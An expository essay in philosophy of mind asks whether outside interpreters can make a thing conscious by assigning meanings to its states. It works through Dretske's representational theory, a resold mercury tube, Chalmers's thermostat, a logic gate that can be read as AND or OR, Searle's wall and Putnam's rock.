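# Consciousness and representations imposed by outside interpreters

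## The question and the terms needed to state it

Philosophers of mind disagree about which things are conscious and why, but it is hard to find a theory on which people can make a thing conscious just by naming it. Eric Schwitzgebel (2014) gives two examples in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*. People do not make a column of mercury conscious by calling it a thermometer, or make a machine conscious by calling it a robot and treating its outputs as speech acts, such as assertions, questions or promises. Whether the machine has experiences seems to be a fact about the machine, regardless of what people call it or intend by it.

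Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, uses these examples in a 2015 paper in *Philosophical Studies* to reply to Fred Dretske, one of the best-known defenders of the view that minds are systems of representations. Dretske held that a conscious being must have representations that do not depend on the minds of others. Schwitzgebel agrees when the others are outside users, but disagrees when they are parts of the thing itself, as citizens are parts of a nation.

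The disagreement raises the general question of which kinds of dependence on other minds, if any, keep a thing from being conscious. Some kinds plainly do not, since people are conscious even though they depend on their parents for their existence and on other speakers for most of their vocabulary.

### Experience, representation and borrowed meaning

A being is phenomenally conscious if it has experiences, so that there is something it is like to be that being. Burning one's tongue on hot soup, for example, feels like something. In ordinary speech, "conscious" can also mean awake, or able to report and reason about something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* explains that the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, the ability to use a state in reasoning and speech. Schwitzgebel's examples concern only phenomenal consciousness.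 Even if a machine could reason about its internal states and report them, one could still ask whether it feels anything.

A representation is a state that stands for something and can therefore be correct or mistaken about it. Dretske's *Experience as Representation* gives the example of a faulty speedometer, which can show 100 miles per hour when nothing is moving at that speed. The possibility of error separates representing from merely carrying information. A tree's rings carry information about its age, but if a bad year leaves the tree one ring short and a forester gets its age wrong, the error is the forester's. A speedometer can itself be wrong because it has the job of carrying information about speed, and a job of this kind is called an indicator function.

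Dretske also separates the vehicle of a representation, which does the representing, from its content, which is what it represents. In a storybook, the ink is the vehicle and a dragon may be part of the content, so the book can contain a story about dragons without containing any dragons. This distinction helps explain why labels seem so powerless. A new label can change the content of a thing's states without changing the vehicle. For example, the mercury in a thermometer stands at the same height whether people read it as a temperature or ignore it. If experience followed the label, a visitor could end the robot's experiences just by deciding that its states represent nothing, and two visitors who disagreed would make it conscious and not conscious at the same time.

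An interpreter is an agent who assigns meanings or functions to the states of a thing. She is external if she is not part of that thing. Suppose red ink in a chess club's ledger means a debt because the treasurer decided it should. If a club's members are parts of it, the treasurer is not an external interpreter. An outside auditor who reads the ledger is external to the club. A feature is observer-relative if it holds only relative to someone's description or use. For example, a stone is a paperweight only relative to the person who puts it on her papers, but its weight doesn't depend on how anyone describes or uses it.

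The ledger raises the question of where meaning comes from. Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", a term that covers beliefs and fears as well as intentions. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, discuss the printed sentence "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". On a common view, which they go on to question, the sentence is about Napoleon only because it belongs to a language that people use to talk about him. It has derived intentionality, which comes from minds. A belief about Napoleon seems to have original intentionality, meaning that it is about him in its own right. Robert Wilson, in *Meaning Making and the Mind of the Externalist*, applies the distinction to speech. When he tells someone that the kangaroo paws are flowering in King's Park, his words mean what they do partly because he has a thought with that meaning, and the thought does not get its meaning from anything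 else that is about something. Road signs and computer programs also seem to have derived intentionality.

Dennett denies that the line is sharp. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that natural selection produced the original intentionality of human minds, so it too has a source. *Defending Non-Derived Content* (2006) replies that his discussion fails to show, for the contents of thoughts, either that humans lack original intentionality or that there is no such thing. This dispute matters less for consciousness than one might expect, because Dretske's condition rules out only dependence on minds. Natural selection is not an agent and has no purposes, so aboutness that comes from it does not depend on anyone's mind.

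Dependence can also be either causal or constitutive. A loaf depends causally on the baker who made it, but it can remain a loaf after the baker leaves. A banknote's status as money depends constitutively on the people who accept it. That status consists partly in their acceptance, so if they all stopped accepting the note, it would be just a piece of paper. Schwitzgebel draws the same contrast when he remarks that a brain's evolutionary and developmental history might play a constitutive role, and not merely a causal one, in fixing its functions and contents. If so, those functions and contents depend constitutively on facts about the past. Similarly, a painting is a genuine Vermeer only because Vermeer painted it, and it remained one after he died.

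### Three claims

The thermometer and the robot can seem to support any of three claims, which commit their holders to more and more:

- The labelling intuition: outsiders cannot make a thing conscious by assigning meanings to its states.
- The external version of the independence criterion: nothing is conscious if all its representations depend on the minds of external agents.
- The general version of the independence criterion: nothing is conscious if its representations depend on the minds of any other agents, including agents that are parts of it.

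Schwitzgebel endorses the external version. He suspects that a wide range of materialists, philosophers who hold that minds are wholly material, "will and should accept" it. In a later book, *The Weirdness of the World*, he repeats the judgement with "theorists" in place of materialists and "representational functions" in place of representations. He cites no survey to show that they will accept it, and his support for the claim that they should is the intuitive appeal of the two examples.

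The general version comes from Dretske's correspondence with Schwitzgebel about whether a nation could be conscious. In 1995 Dretske had excluded representations that derive from the purposes of a thing's "designers, builders, and users". In the correspondence he widened this to dependence on others, which includes agents inside the thing. Anyone who accepts the general version must also accept the external version, because external agents are among the others. But someone could accept only the external version, denying experience to anything that gets all its meanings from outside while still allowing it to a thing that gets them from minds within it.

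### From labels to the independence criterion

A label is not enough to make a thing conscious, but this does not show that a labelled thing lacks consciousness. It is easy to step from the labelling intuition to the external version without noticing this. Similarly, a doctor cannot cure a patient by signing a certificate of health, but it does not follow that everyone with a certificate is ill. The mercury might be conscious on some other ground. Most people will think that it is not, and they are probably right, but the label does not show that they are.

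Someone can accept the labelling intuition and reject the external version without contradiction. Integrated information theory, which some scientists take seriously, provides an example. The theory, proposed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, holds that consciousness arises wherever a system integrates information. Schwitzgebel reports that Tononi accepts that even a photodiode, a simple component that responds to light, could have a single bit's worth of consciousness. Suppose an engineer installs a photodiode in a refrigerator and lets its state mean "the door is open". Tononi can agree that she adds no experience by doing so, and still hold that the photodiode already had a tiny amount of experience, even if every representation it has came from her.

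To close the gap, we need the premise that consciousness requires representations. Suppose this is true, and suppose that some machine is conscious although outsiders assigned every one of its representations. Without those assignments, the machine would have no representations and therefore no experiences. The outsiders would then have made the difference between a conscious machine and an unconscious one merely by assigning meanings, which the labelling intuition rules out. So anything conscious must have at least one representation that outsiders did not assign.

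The argument applies only to representations that outsiders assign. A designer who builds a machine does more than label it. She puts in parts that would keep working even if everybody forgot her, and the labelling intuition gives no reason to think that this kind of dependence excludes experience. Schwitzgebel's sentence is about representations that depend "in this way" on external agents. Without those three words, the external version covers far more than his two examples support.

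Representational theories of consciousness supply the missing premise that experiences are representations. In *Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske defends the thesis that all mental facts are representational facts, and elsewhere he argues that the felt character of a perceptual experience consists entirely in the properties that the experience represents things as having. One of his reasons is that a person can have an experience as of an orange pumpkin when nothing around her or in her head is orange and pumpkin-shaped. Dretske thinks experience is like a story in this respect, since a story can be about a pumpkin without there being one. But people give words their meaning, whereas Dretske writes that "no one, presumably, gave the events occurring in our brains their meaning". If experiences are representations, their meaning must not be borrowed from interpreters.

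Many philosophers do not accept this picture. Alston (2005), in *Perception and Representation*, denies that the character of perceptual experience consists in representing an object as being some way. He thinks experience consists in the object appearing some way to the perceiver. Block and Christopher Peacocke hold that what a mental state is about cannot account for what it is like to be in it. Block and John Searle tie consciousness to something like human biology. None of these positions entails that some conscious beings have no representations of their own, but anyone who holds one needs a separate reason to accept the external version.

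Some opponents of representational theories have such a reason. They believe that aboutness derives from experience, and if experience always brings some aboutness with it, then every conscious being has representations of its own. The external version would then be true, but these philosophers would explain it differently from Dretske. He holds that a thing with only borrowed meanings lacks experience because it lacks representations of the right kind, while they hold that its lack of experience explains why it lacks such representations.

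### One borrowed meaning among many

The word "all" matters in the external version. Suppose a nurse whose watch has stopped needs to time a minute. She knows that her patient's heart beats about sixty times a minute at rest, so she puts two fingers on the patient's wrist and uses the pulse as a clock. Each beat stands for a second, and the clock can be wrong because the pulse speeds up if something frightens the patient. The pulse's role as a clock is observer-relative and ends when the nurse stops counting. Meanwhile, the patient sees the lamp on the ceiling and feels the fingers on her wrist, and she needs no help from the nurse to do either.

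The patient stays conscious while the nurse counts the pulse, so a single imposed representation is not enough to rule out consciousness. What she imposes on the pulse takes nothing away from the patient's own seeing and feeling, and neither would ten more nurses using the patient's breathing and temperature in ten other ways. The general version of the claim must therefore also be limited to things whose representations are all imposed, although its usual wording leaves out "all".

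Applying the criterion requires examining every representation in a thing. A robot's sounds may mean only what its listeners take them to mean, but some state inside it may also track the wall ahead and steer it away. The listeners' habits do not settle whether that state represents the wall independently of anyone's purposes. Even a thing that has one representation of its own, and so is not ruled out by the external version, may fail to be conscious for other reasons.

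The word "all" also limits what the external version rules out. Suppose a machine has one representation of its own and no experiences. The external version does not rule out that outsiders could make it conscious by adding labels, since not all of its representations would depend on the outsiders. Only the labelling intuition rules that out, so a defender of the external version has to accept both.

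In Schwitzgebel's two examples, the labels come from people who use the thing now. Representations that depend on present readers last only as long as the reading does, as the nurse's clock shows. Representations can also depend on designers, who give a part its job. The part may keep working after they die, and it is disputable whether its job still depends on them then. Representations can also depend on history, which may include designers and teachers, or only natural selection and the creature's own learning. Finally, they can depend on the entity's own parts, when the agents who supply the meanings are inside it, like the treasurer in the chess club. This last kind of dependence counts against consciousness on the general version but not on the external one.

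## A mercury column called a thermometer

Dretske built his theory of representation on instruments, and he uses it to explain why calling a mercury column a thermometer cannot give it experiences. On his account, an instrument can carry information about a condition without representing it, and can represent a condition without experiencing anything.

### Carrying information and having the job of carrying it

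In Dretske's sense, a state indicates a condition if the state would not have occurred without that condition. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, because it would not be ringing otherwise. Stich (1990) explains in *Building Belief* that this dependence need not be a law of nature. In a neighbourhood where animals often press the buttons, a ringing bell does not indicate that a person has called. A bell, like a tree's rings, cannot indicate something false, because if it rings when nobody is there, it has not indicated a visitor.

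An instrument can indicate something without representing it. In *Naturalizing Phenomenology?*, McIntyre (1999) gives the example of a thermometer that stays below 0°C for a long time, which may indicate that sweater sales will rise. The thermometer does not represent sweater sales, because people do not make thermometers to provide information about them. *Naturalizing the Mind* (1995) holds that a system represents a property if and only if it has the function of indicating that property. The system indicates the property by taking on different states for its different values, as mercury stands at different heights for different temperatures.

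Very simple things satisfy this definition, as Dretske (1984) had already acknowledged in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation*. A tachometer represents how fast a car's engine is turning, and a doorbell represents whether someone is pressing the button. A nerve cell that fires when an edge appears in a certain part of the visual field represents that edge. Dretske thought this was enough to begin explaining perception and belief, and he compared the cognitive system to a simple gauge.

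A speedometer can misrepresent speed because it has a function. That function determines which property the speedometer represents, but not which car it represents. McIntyre notes that the same speedometer in the same state would represent a different car if a mechanic had installed it in that car.

### One tube, sold twice

Suppose a glassblower makes a narrow upright tube that is closed at the bottom and open at the top. A short column of mercury inside the tube traps some air beneath it, and the mercury rises and falls as the air expands and shrinks. Air expands when it gets warmer and shrinks when the pressure on it increases, so the height of the mercury depends on both temperature and pressure. If we ignore the small weight of the mercury, the height in this tube is

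height in millimetres = 100 × temperature in kelvins ÷ pressure in kilopascals.

At 27°C, which is about 300 kelvins, and a pressure of 100 kilopascals, the mercury stands at 300 millimetres. If the room warms by 6 degrees, the mercury rises to 306. It also rises to about 306 if the room stays at 27°C and a storm lowers the pressure to 98 kilopascals.

The tube is marked only with a scale in millimetres. A shop sells it as a thermometer, with a leaflet for turning heights into temperatures. The leaflet assumes a pressure of 100 kilopascals, so a height of 306 millimetres stands for 33°C. Later the owner sells the tube, unaltered, as a pressure gauge, with a new leaflet that assumes a temperature of 27°C. A height of 306 millimetres now stands for 98 kilopascals.

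| Conditions in the room | Height | Sold as a thermometer | Sold as a pressure gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33°C, 100 kPa | 306 mm | 33°C: correct | 98 kPa: wrong by 2 kPa |
| 27°C, 98 kPa | 306 mm | 33°C: wrong by 6 degrees | 98 kPa: correct |

The resale changes what counts as an error, and so what counts as a repair. Putting the tube in a chamber held at 100 kilopascals would make it a better thermometer and a useless pressure gauge. But the resale does not change the glass, the air or the mercury, or how the mercury will move when the weather changes.

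It does not change what the tube indicates either. A height of 306 millimetres guarantees only a certain ratio of temperature to pressure. It does not guarantee a temperature of 33°C or a pressure of 98 kilopascals, since 30°C and 99 kilopascals together would produce the same height. *Problems of representation II* (Ryder, 2009) describes a similar problem with an alcohol thermometer. A column 3.5 centimetres high normally means the temperature is 10°C, but if some alcohol has leaked through a hole in the glass, the temperature may really be 12°C. In his early work Dretske responded that a state carries information only relative to certain background conditions, such as intact glass. Steady pressure is a background condition in the thermometer's leaflet, and steady temperature is one in the gauge's leaflet. The sellers' purposes therefore determine both what the tube represents and what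 its users must assume.

It is reasonable to let the user decide what an instrument like the tube represents. Ryder warns that applying this approach to every mental state leads to an infinite regress. A user can give the tube a meaning only because she has thoughts about temperature or pressure. If her thoughts needed an interpreter too, so would the interpreter's thoughts, and so on. Some representations must therefore have content without anyone interpreting them.

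### Functions that nobody assigns

Dretske calls the tube a conventional representation, because its function comes from the purposes of the people who sell and use it. He thinks living things contain natural representations, whose functions come from evolution or learning. According to McIntyre, a system has a natural function of indicating a property when indicating the property is useful to the system, the system can use the information in its further responses, and evolution has selected the system for indicating it.

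Learning can give an internal state a function within an animal's lifetime. Stich illustrates Dretske's account with a hungry rat in a box, where pressing a bar produces food only while a light is on. A state inside the rat already indicates that the light is on, but at first it doesn't affect bar pressing. Training makes that state cause the rat to press the bar. On Dretske's account, this happens because the state indicates that the light is on, and indicating this becomes the state's function. The experimenter designed the box and chose the rewards, but she didn't decide what any state inside the rat would represent.

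Stich doubts that training gives the rat's state one definite meaning. The state indicates the light, but it also indicates that the experimenter has closed a switch and that pressing the bar will produce food. Why should its function be to indicate the light rather than the food? An engineer can settle this question for a thermometer by explaining what she built it to do, but nobody can settle it that way for the rat.

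This is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that experiences are natural representations. Suppose a fish has a bubble of gas in its body and swims upwards when the bubble shrinks. Both cold and pressure shrink the bubble, much as they lower the mercury in the resold tube. Deep water is usually colder than shallow water and always under more pressure, and the fish's ancestors survived because they left it in time. If evolution does not settle whether the bubble's function was to indicate cold, pressure or depth, Dretske's theory leaves open whether the fish feels cold or pressure. But the fish presumably feels one way rather than another, if it feels anything at all.

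In *Indication and adaptation*, Godfrey-Smith (1992) goes further than Stich and argues that Dretske's attempt to explain representation by combining correlation and function fails, although he thinks aspects of the failure point towards a better theory. Both criticisms make it harder to say what living things have that the thermometer lacks, but neither makes the thermometer more likely to have experiences.

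### From natural representation to experience

Dretske distinguishes natural functions that are inherited, which he calls systemic, from those acquired through an individual's own learning. He identifies experiences with states that represent systemically, and thoughts with states whose representational properties are acquired. In *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Skokowski illustrates this with a child who sees a tree for the first time. An adult standing in the same place has the same visual experience, but only the adult believes that the object is a tree.

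The pointer on a speedometer with a blank dial moves with the car's speed, but the driver can't do much with it until someone marks numbers on the dial. Then she can use it to decide when to brake. Learning is like adding the numbers. Most people can experience hundreds of different colours but sort them into only a few dozen categories, just as the pointer can take many more positions than the dial has marks.

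But not every inherited representation is an experience. On a theory of vision that Skokowski cites, the visual system detects zero-crossings, roughly the places where the light in an image changes abruptly. Evolution gave these detectors their function, so they are systemic representations, but people do not experience zero-crossings. Dretske therefore adds a condition, which he shares with the philosopher Gareth Evans. A systemic representation is an experience only if it can become an acquired one, as when a person learns to form beliefs from what she sees. Zero-crossings do not meet this condition because people cannot learn to form beliefs from them. The child's view of the tree meets it even though she has not yet learned what trees are, because she could learn this from such experiences.

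Other philosophers, including David Rosenthal and Peter Carruthers, analyse conscious states in terms of higher-order states that represent them, according to *The Representational Character of Experience*. On such a view, a thermometer might lack experience because nothing in it monitors its own states. Skokowski reports two objections from Dretske. Children begin to understand that they represent things only between the ages of three and four, but two-year-olds are surely conscious. And an observer who is briefly shown seven playing cards and then eight may believe both times that there were seven, although the two sights differed. Dretske therefore holds that a creature can have experiences without noticing that it has them.

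He explains what an experience is like by what it represents, so he can also treat a hallucination like a reading from a faulty instrument. A person who hallucinates a blue vase is in the same type of internal state, with the same function, as a person who sees one, but there is no vase.

### Why Dretske denies the thermometer experience

Dretske holds that every experience is a natural representation. A thermometer represents temperature only because people made it for that purpose, so all its representations are conventional. He therefore concludes that it has no experiences. The same conclusion applies to the resold tube, whether the owner keeps the thermometer's leaflet or the pressure gauge's.

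The thermometer also fails because nothing in a mercury column could use its height to form a belief. Suppose a plant had evolved a similar column in its stem that opened its pores in hot weather. The column would have a natural function, but if the plant could not learn or believe anything, Dretske would have to treat the column like a detector of zero-crossings. People who are sure that a thermometer feels nothing may therefore be responding to how little it can do rather than to where its function came from.

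A thermostat is a slightly better test, because it acts on what it represents. Dretske requires this of any representation in a cognitive system. His counterexample is a picture of a black horse that someone uses to cover a hole in a wall. A picture of a white cow would cover the hole just as well, so what the picture shows makes no difference. In a thermostat, the metal strip that bends with the temperature switches the furnace on because the room is cold. But the strip has this function only because a designer gave it one, and the thermostat has no beliefs either. To find out whether the source of the function matters by itself, we would need a machine that learned and formed beliefs.

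It is also not obvious that a thermometer's function is conventional. A 1997 critical notice of the book, *Fred Dretske, Naturalizing the Mind*, outlines the philosopher Ruth Millikan's account of function. Roughly, a device has the function of doing something if its ancestors did it and this explains why the device does it. Thermometers appear to meet this condition. Manufacturers copy earlier thermometers because those indicated temperature. Dretske can reply that the copying depends on what manufacturers want, whereas nobody had to want anything for eyes to evolve. This difference is real and fits his definition of a conventional representation, but it does not yet explain why a function that depends on people's purposes cannot give rise to experience.

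The new leaflet changes nothing inside the tube, but Dretske cannot use this to explain why the leaflet doesn't make the tube conscious. In a passage that McIntyre quotes, he writes that the facts that make brain states mental are "outside the head". In his view, two heads could be physically indistinguishable, and only one of them might have thoughts and experiences because their histories differ. Two identical tubes in boxes with different leaflets differ in much the same way. If a leaflet cannot make a tube conscious because it leaves the tube unchanged, it is hard to see how the evolutionary past could make the difference between two identical brains.

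Dretske therefore needs some other reason to treat purposes and evolution differently. The regress that Ryder describes provides part of one. Purposes are mental states, so they cannot be the source of all meaning, whereas evolution has no purposes that need explaining. This is a good argument that some minds must have natural representations, but it does not show that every conscious being must have them. People who have natural representations could still give meanings to something else without restarting the regress.

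### Whether experience resembles a gauge

McIntyre has a more basic objection to the claim that experiences are natural representations. He discusses Dretske's example of a parasite that attaches to a host only if the host's surface is almost exactly 18°C. When the parasite attaches, it experiences the host as being at 18°C. Dretske infers that the quality of the parasite's experience is the property of being at 18°C. He concludes that anyone who knows what it is to be at that temperature knows all there is to know about the quality of the experience.

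McIntyre finds this strange. People know how warm and cold things feel even if they don't know what temperature is in physics. He also recalls George Berkeley's observation that the same water can feel cool to one hand and warm to the other. The water has a single temperature, so if both feelings represent that temperature, the difference between them cannot lie in what they represent.

A defender of Dretske has a fairly good reply to the water example. Perhaps each hand represents the water as warmer or colder than the hand itself. If one hand has been in ice and the other near a fire, the two feelings represent different properties, and both may be accurate. We could build a pair of instruments that behaved the same way.

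But this does not answer McIntyre's main complaint that Dretske relies on an ambiguity. Dretske starts from the claim that the qualities of experience are "the way things seem", which few people would dispute. McIntyre compares this with asking how Degas depicted women. The answer could be "as dancers", which describes the women in the pictures, or "impressionistically", which describes how he depicted them. The way the host seems to the parasite can similarly mean the temperature the host seems to have, or what it is like for the parasite to sense that temperature. If the phrase means the temperature, Dretske has assumed what he set out to prove, and if it means what the sensing is like, his conclusion doesn't follow. Dretske even grants that someone could know what temperature is without knowing what it is like to feel it.

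As a thermometer, the resold tube can represent the air as being at 18°C, the same property the parasite represents. Dretske denies that the tube feels anything, so representing 18°C cannot be enough for an experience of 18°C. The difference must lie in the source of the function and its connection to belief. But neither appears in the quality of the experience, which Dretske identifies with the temperature alone. In *Naturalizing the Mind*, he also observes that a representational function does not by itself make a state an experience, and he is uneasy that, on his theory, matter can produce experience only if it has the right evolutionary history.

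McIntyre's objection does not refute all of Dretske's position. Natural representation could be necessary for experience without explaining what experience is, just as oxygen is necessary for a candle flame but does not fully explain it. The conclusion about thermometers requires only that natural representation is necessary. But Dretske's main reason for thinking it necessary is that experiences are natural representations, so anyone McIntyre persuades will need a different reason.

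### Chalmers and the thermostat

In *The Conscious Mind*, the philosopher David Chalmers (1996) takes seriously the idea that a thermostat has experiences. He believes that the physical facts do not by themselves logically guarantee experience, and that basic laws of nature must connect the two. One candidate law uses a sense of information that derives from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. In this sense, a system carries information when it is in one of several different possible states, regardless of what the states are about or whether anybody interprets them. Chalmers suggests that whenever a physical system realises information, there is corresponding experience.

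A thermostat has three information states: one leads to heating, one to cooling and one to no action. If all information comes with experience, the thermostat has three different experiences with no further structure. Chalmers first compares them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, then says even this is too rich. The thermostat would have something more like a bare flash of experience, without thought or self-awareness.

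Chalmers reaches this idea by starting with people and moving to simpler and simpler creatures. Dogs and mice are very probably conscious, and he sees little reason to think that experience suddenly stops at fish or slugs. A slug can make fewer distinctions than a mouse, so its experience is presumably simpler. A thermostat makes only one or two distinctions that affect what it does, so it seems to him a natural place to find the simplest experience. *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"* discusses a philosopher's attempt to model consciousness with a small artificial neural network. In it, Chalmers imagines a creature that has lost every sense except that of hot and cold. The creature would still experience something, although it could distinguish no more than a thermostat can.

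Chalmers also argues that any exact level of complexity at which experience began would seem arbitrary, and that if experience is a basic feature of nature, it would be odd for it to appear only late in the history of the universe and only in a few complicated things. The first argument is not very strong, since it assumes that no system can be on the borderline of consciousness. Chalmers suggests that simple systems might have only some ingredient of experience, in which case full experience could appear gradually. He describes the ideas in this part of the book as the most likely to be entirely wrong, and leaves open the possibility that only some kinds of information come with experience.

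None of these arguments depends on what people call a thermostat or use it for. Suppose a museum buys one, leaves it connected to the furnace and labels it a sculpture. It still has three states, which lead to heating, cooling or no action, so Chalmers has the same reason as before to think it has experiences. An engineer might object that she built the thermostat and put no consciousness in. Chalmers replies that parents don't put consciousness into a child's brain as a separate ingredient either.

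He does let descriptions matter at one point. He would rather say that a rock contains conscious systems than that the rock is conscious, because people pick out a rock as an object and not as a system that processes information. But the description affects only whose experiences they are. If he is right, the experiences exist whether or not anybody picks out the systems that have them.

Chalmers's view is therefore compatible with the labelling intuition, as is Tononi's view of the photodiode. The museum can't give the thermostat experiences or take them away by renaming it. The mercury column might be conscious too, since on his view there is information wherever there is causation. Most people will find this absurd, and Chalmers challenges them to name something obviously necessary for experience that the thermostat lacks.

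Dretske can point to a difference that is not obvious, which is that a mouse's senses have natural functions and a thermostat's parts do not. This gives him a boundary that does not depend on an arbitrary number of parts, so a slug could be on one side and a very complicated thermostat on the other. But his boundary depends on the past, and Chalmers doubts that the past can matter in this way. He considers whether two physically identical people could see different colours because one was born in the northern hemisphere and the other in the southern. He grants that this is coherent but finds it implausible, because distant events would have to affect present experience without working through the person's present physical structure.

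The same objection applies to Dretske's two identical heads. Dretske accepts that history can make this difference, even for Swampman, an imaginary duplicate of a person formed by chance, with no evolutionary past. Someone who agrees with Chalmers about history must give up Dretske's reason for denying that the thermometer has experiences. She can still argue that a mercury column is too simple to have them, but then it no longer matters who gave the column its function.

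## A logic gate and a rock read as computers

Nobody can read a temperature from the resold tube without a leaflet. Computers seem different, since a pocket calculator appears to add numbers whether or not anyone looks at its screen. Many people also think that brains compute. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (Campero, Shiller and colleagues, 2025) uses the name "computational functionalism" for the popular view that computational organisation determines consciousness. On this view, a machine that ran the same computation as a conscious brain would be conscious too. But if people assign computations to machines as the shop owner assigned readings to the tube, the view implies that people also decide which machines are conscious.

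### One gate, two functions

Engineers build computers from logic gates, small circuits whose output voltage depends on their input voltages. In *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026), Bishop and Nasuto discuss a gate with two inputs and one output, an example they credit to a 2013 paper by Spencer and colleagues. Each wire is at either 0 or 5 volts, and the output is at 5 volts only when both inputs are.

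| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If 5 V means true | If 0 V means true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 V | 0 V | 0 V | false, false → false | true, true → true |
| 0 V | 5 V | 0 V | false, true → false | true, false → true |
| 5 V | 0 V | 0 V | true, false → false | false, true → true |
| 5 V | 5 V | 5 V | true, true → true | false, false → false |

If 5 volts means true, the output is true only when both inputs are true, so the gate computes AND. If 0 volts means true, the output of the same gate is true when at least one input is true, so it computes OR.

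Suppose a factory uses this gate in a metal press with two buttons, so that the worker must keep both hands away from the blade. Each button sends 5 volts while the worker holds it down, and the press falls only when the gate's output is at 5 volts. One engineer calls the circuit an AND gate, because the press falls if the left button and the right button are down. Another calls it an OR gate, because the press stays up if the left button or the right button is up. Both are right, and they agree about what the press will do in every case.

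The same outputs would also be faults on both readings. If the output dropped to 0 volts while the worker held both buttons down, the gate would be wrong on either one. With the tube's two leaflets, by contrast, a height that was correct for the thermometer could be an error for the pressure gauge.

An interpreter cannot read every function into the gate. Someone who decided separately what 5 volts means on each of the three wires could choose among eight readings, each giving a different function, but sixteen functions take two true-or-false inputs to one true-or-false output. The gate does not compute "exactly one input is true" on any of these readings, because that function gives one answer in two rows of the table and the other answer in the other two, while this gate's output is different in only one row.

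Bishop and Nasuto accept that fewer functions consistently fit a logical system as it becomes more complex. In some circuits, swapping the two labels throughout leaves the function unchanged. One example is a circuit that adds three binary digits and shows the total on two output wires, one for twos and one for ones. If its inputs are at 5, 5 and 0 volts, the twos wire is at 5 volts and the ones wire is at 0. If 5 volts means 1, the circuit has added 1, 1 and 0 to get 2, and if 0 volts means 1, it has added 0, 0 and 1 to get 1, which is also correct.

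Bishop and Nasuto still think that what a circuit computes always depends partly on how an observer maps voltages to truth values. They conclude that computational structure cannot by itself be the basis of consciousness, because it has significance only for an observer.

### Searle's wall

John Searle had already argued for a more general claim in a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association, *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* Alan Turing defined computation in terms of a machine that rewrites 0s and 1s on a tape. A home computer contains only physical states that people can treat as 0s and 1s, and almost anything can be treated this way. Searle mentions Ned Block's example of gates operated by cats, mice and cheese, in which a cat strains at its leash and pulls a gate open.

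Searle contrasts computers with carburettors. A carburettor has to produce certain physical effects, so people can make one from brass or steel but not from pigeons. A computer only needs states to which someone can assign 0s and 1s. Searle calls these symbols and the rules for manipulating them "syntax" and concludes that syntax is not intrinsic to physics. A physicist who knew everything about the voltages in a machine would find no further fact about which of them were 1s.

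This argument differs from Searle's better-known Chinese Room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows a program for manipulating Chinese symbols. The Chinese Room concerns whether running a program is enough for understanding, and Searle assumed there was a fact about which program the man was running. He now denies that there is such a fact about a machine unless somebody interprets it. He makes an exception for a person who does long division by consciously following the steps, because she gives the symbols their role herself.

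To show how easily one can assign a program to an object, Searle claims that the wall behind his back is running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, he says, it is running every program, including any program that a brain runs.

Searle thinks a stricter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, for example by requiring the right causal relations between the states of a program. But he doesn't think this would make computation intrinsic to physics. He compares computers to chairs. We might find natural objects shaped like chairs, but they could function as chairs only if somebody used or regarded them as chairs.

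The comparison helps Searle less than it first appears to. A chair-shaped boulder on an uninhabited island could hold a person even if nobody has ever sat on it. If some effect depended only on the boulder's shape and strength, it wouldn't matter whether anyone called the boulder a chair. Searle also grants that we could discover a pattern of events in his brain that matched the running of a text editor. A computational functionalist can reply that consciousness depends on such patterns, whether or not they deserve the name "computation".

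Searle answers that a pattern has no causal powers beyond those of the material that has it. We do not explain how a typewriter works by pointing out what it has in common with a word processor. This may be a good objection to computational functionalism, but it has nothing to do with observers. The wall is a more serious problem for functionalists, because if every large object contains every pattern, then a pattern cannot be what distinguishes brains from walls.

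### Putnam's rock

Searle does not explain how to find WordStar in a wall. Hilary Putnam, who had done more than almost anyone to popularise computational functionalism, gave a method in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. Chalmers sets out this method and then criticises it in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996).

A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a limited number of states and rules for which state comes next. A simple one has two states, A and B. A always leads to B and B always leads to A, so the machine runs A, B, A, B indefinitely. Suppose a rock in the morning sun warms by one degree a minute for four minutes.

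| Time | Temperature of the rock | State of the rock | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 to 12:01 | 20 to 21°C | first | A |
| 12:01 to 12:02 | 21 to 22°C | second | B |
| 12:02 to 12:03 | 22 to 23°C | third | A |
| 12:03 to 12:04 | 23 to 24°C | fourth | B |

We group the rock's first state with its third, and its second with its fourth. The rock counts as in A when its temperature is between 20 and 21 degrees or between 22 and 23, and in B when it is between 21 and 22 or between 23 and 24. So during these four minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, as the automaton does.

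The same rock can match other automata. For one that runs A, B, C, A, we group the first state with the fourth and leave the second and third on their own. Putnam uses the rock's complete physical state rather than its temperature, which might return to an earlier value. He thinks the complete state never repeats because radiation from natural clocks always reaches the rock. As long as no state repeats, we can group the states to match any automaton that takes no input, over any length of time.

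Putnam's groups look artificial, but Chalmers does not reject them for that reason. If there is a fact about whether a thing has a mind, the line between natural and artificial groups would also have to be a matter of fact, and he doubts that anyone can draw a useful line of that kind.

Anyone who thinks that running the right computation is enough for consciousness must decide which groupings count. If they all count, the rock runs whatever a conscious brain runs, so it is conscious too. Bishop and Nasuto defend an argument of this kind, which Bishop calls "Dancing with Pixies". They say that if computation were enough, clouds, rivers and the economy could also have experiences. A conscious rock would not violate the labelling intuition, since it would be conscious whether or not anyone had thought of the groupings. But the theory would not explain why people are conscious, because it would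 apply equally to rocks.

The functionalist might reply that a grouping counts only if somebody actually uses it to interpret the rock. Then the rock would not be conscious without a reader, and a reader could make it conscious just by assigning meanings to its states, which contradicts the labelling intuition. A geologist could even record the rock's temperature on Monday and work out the groups on Tuesday. Whether the rock had experiences on Monday would then depend on what she did on Tuesday.

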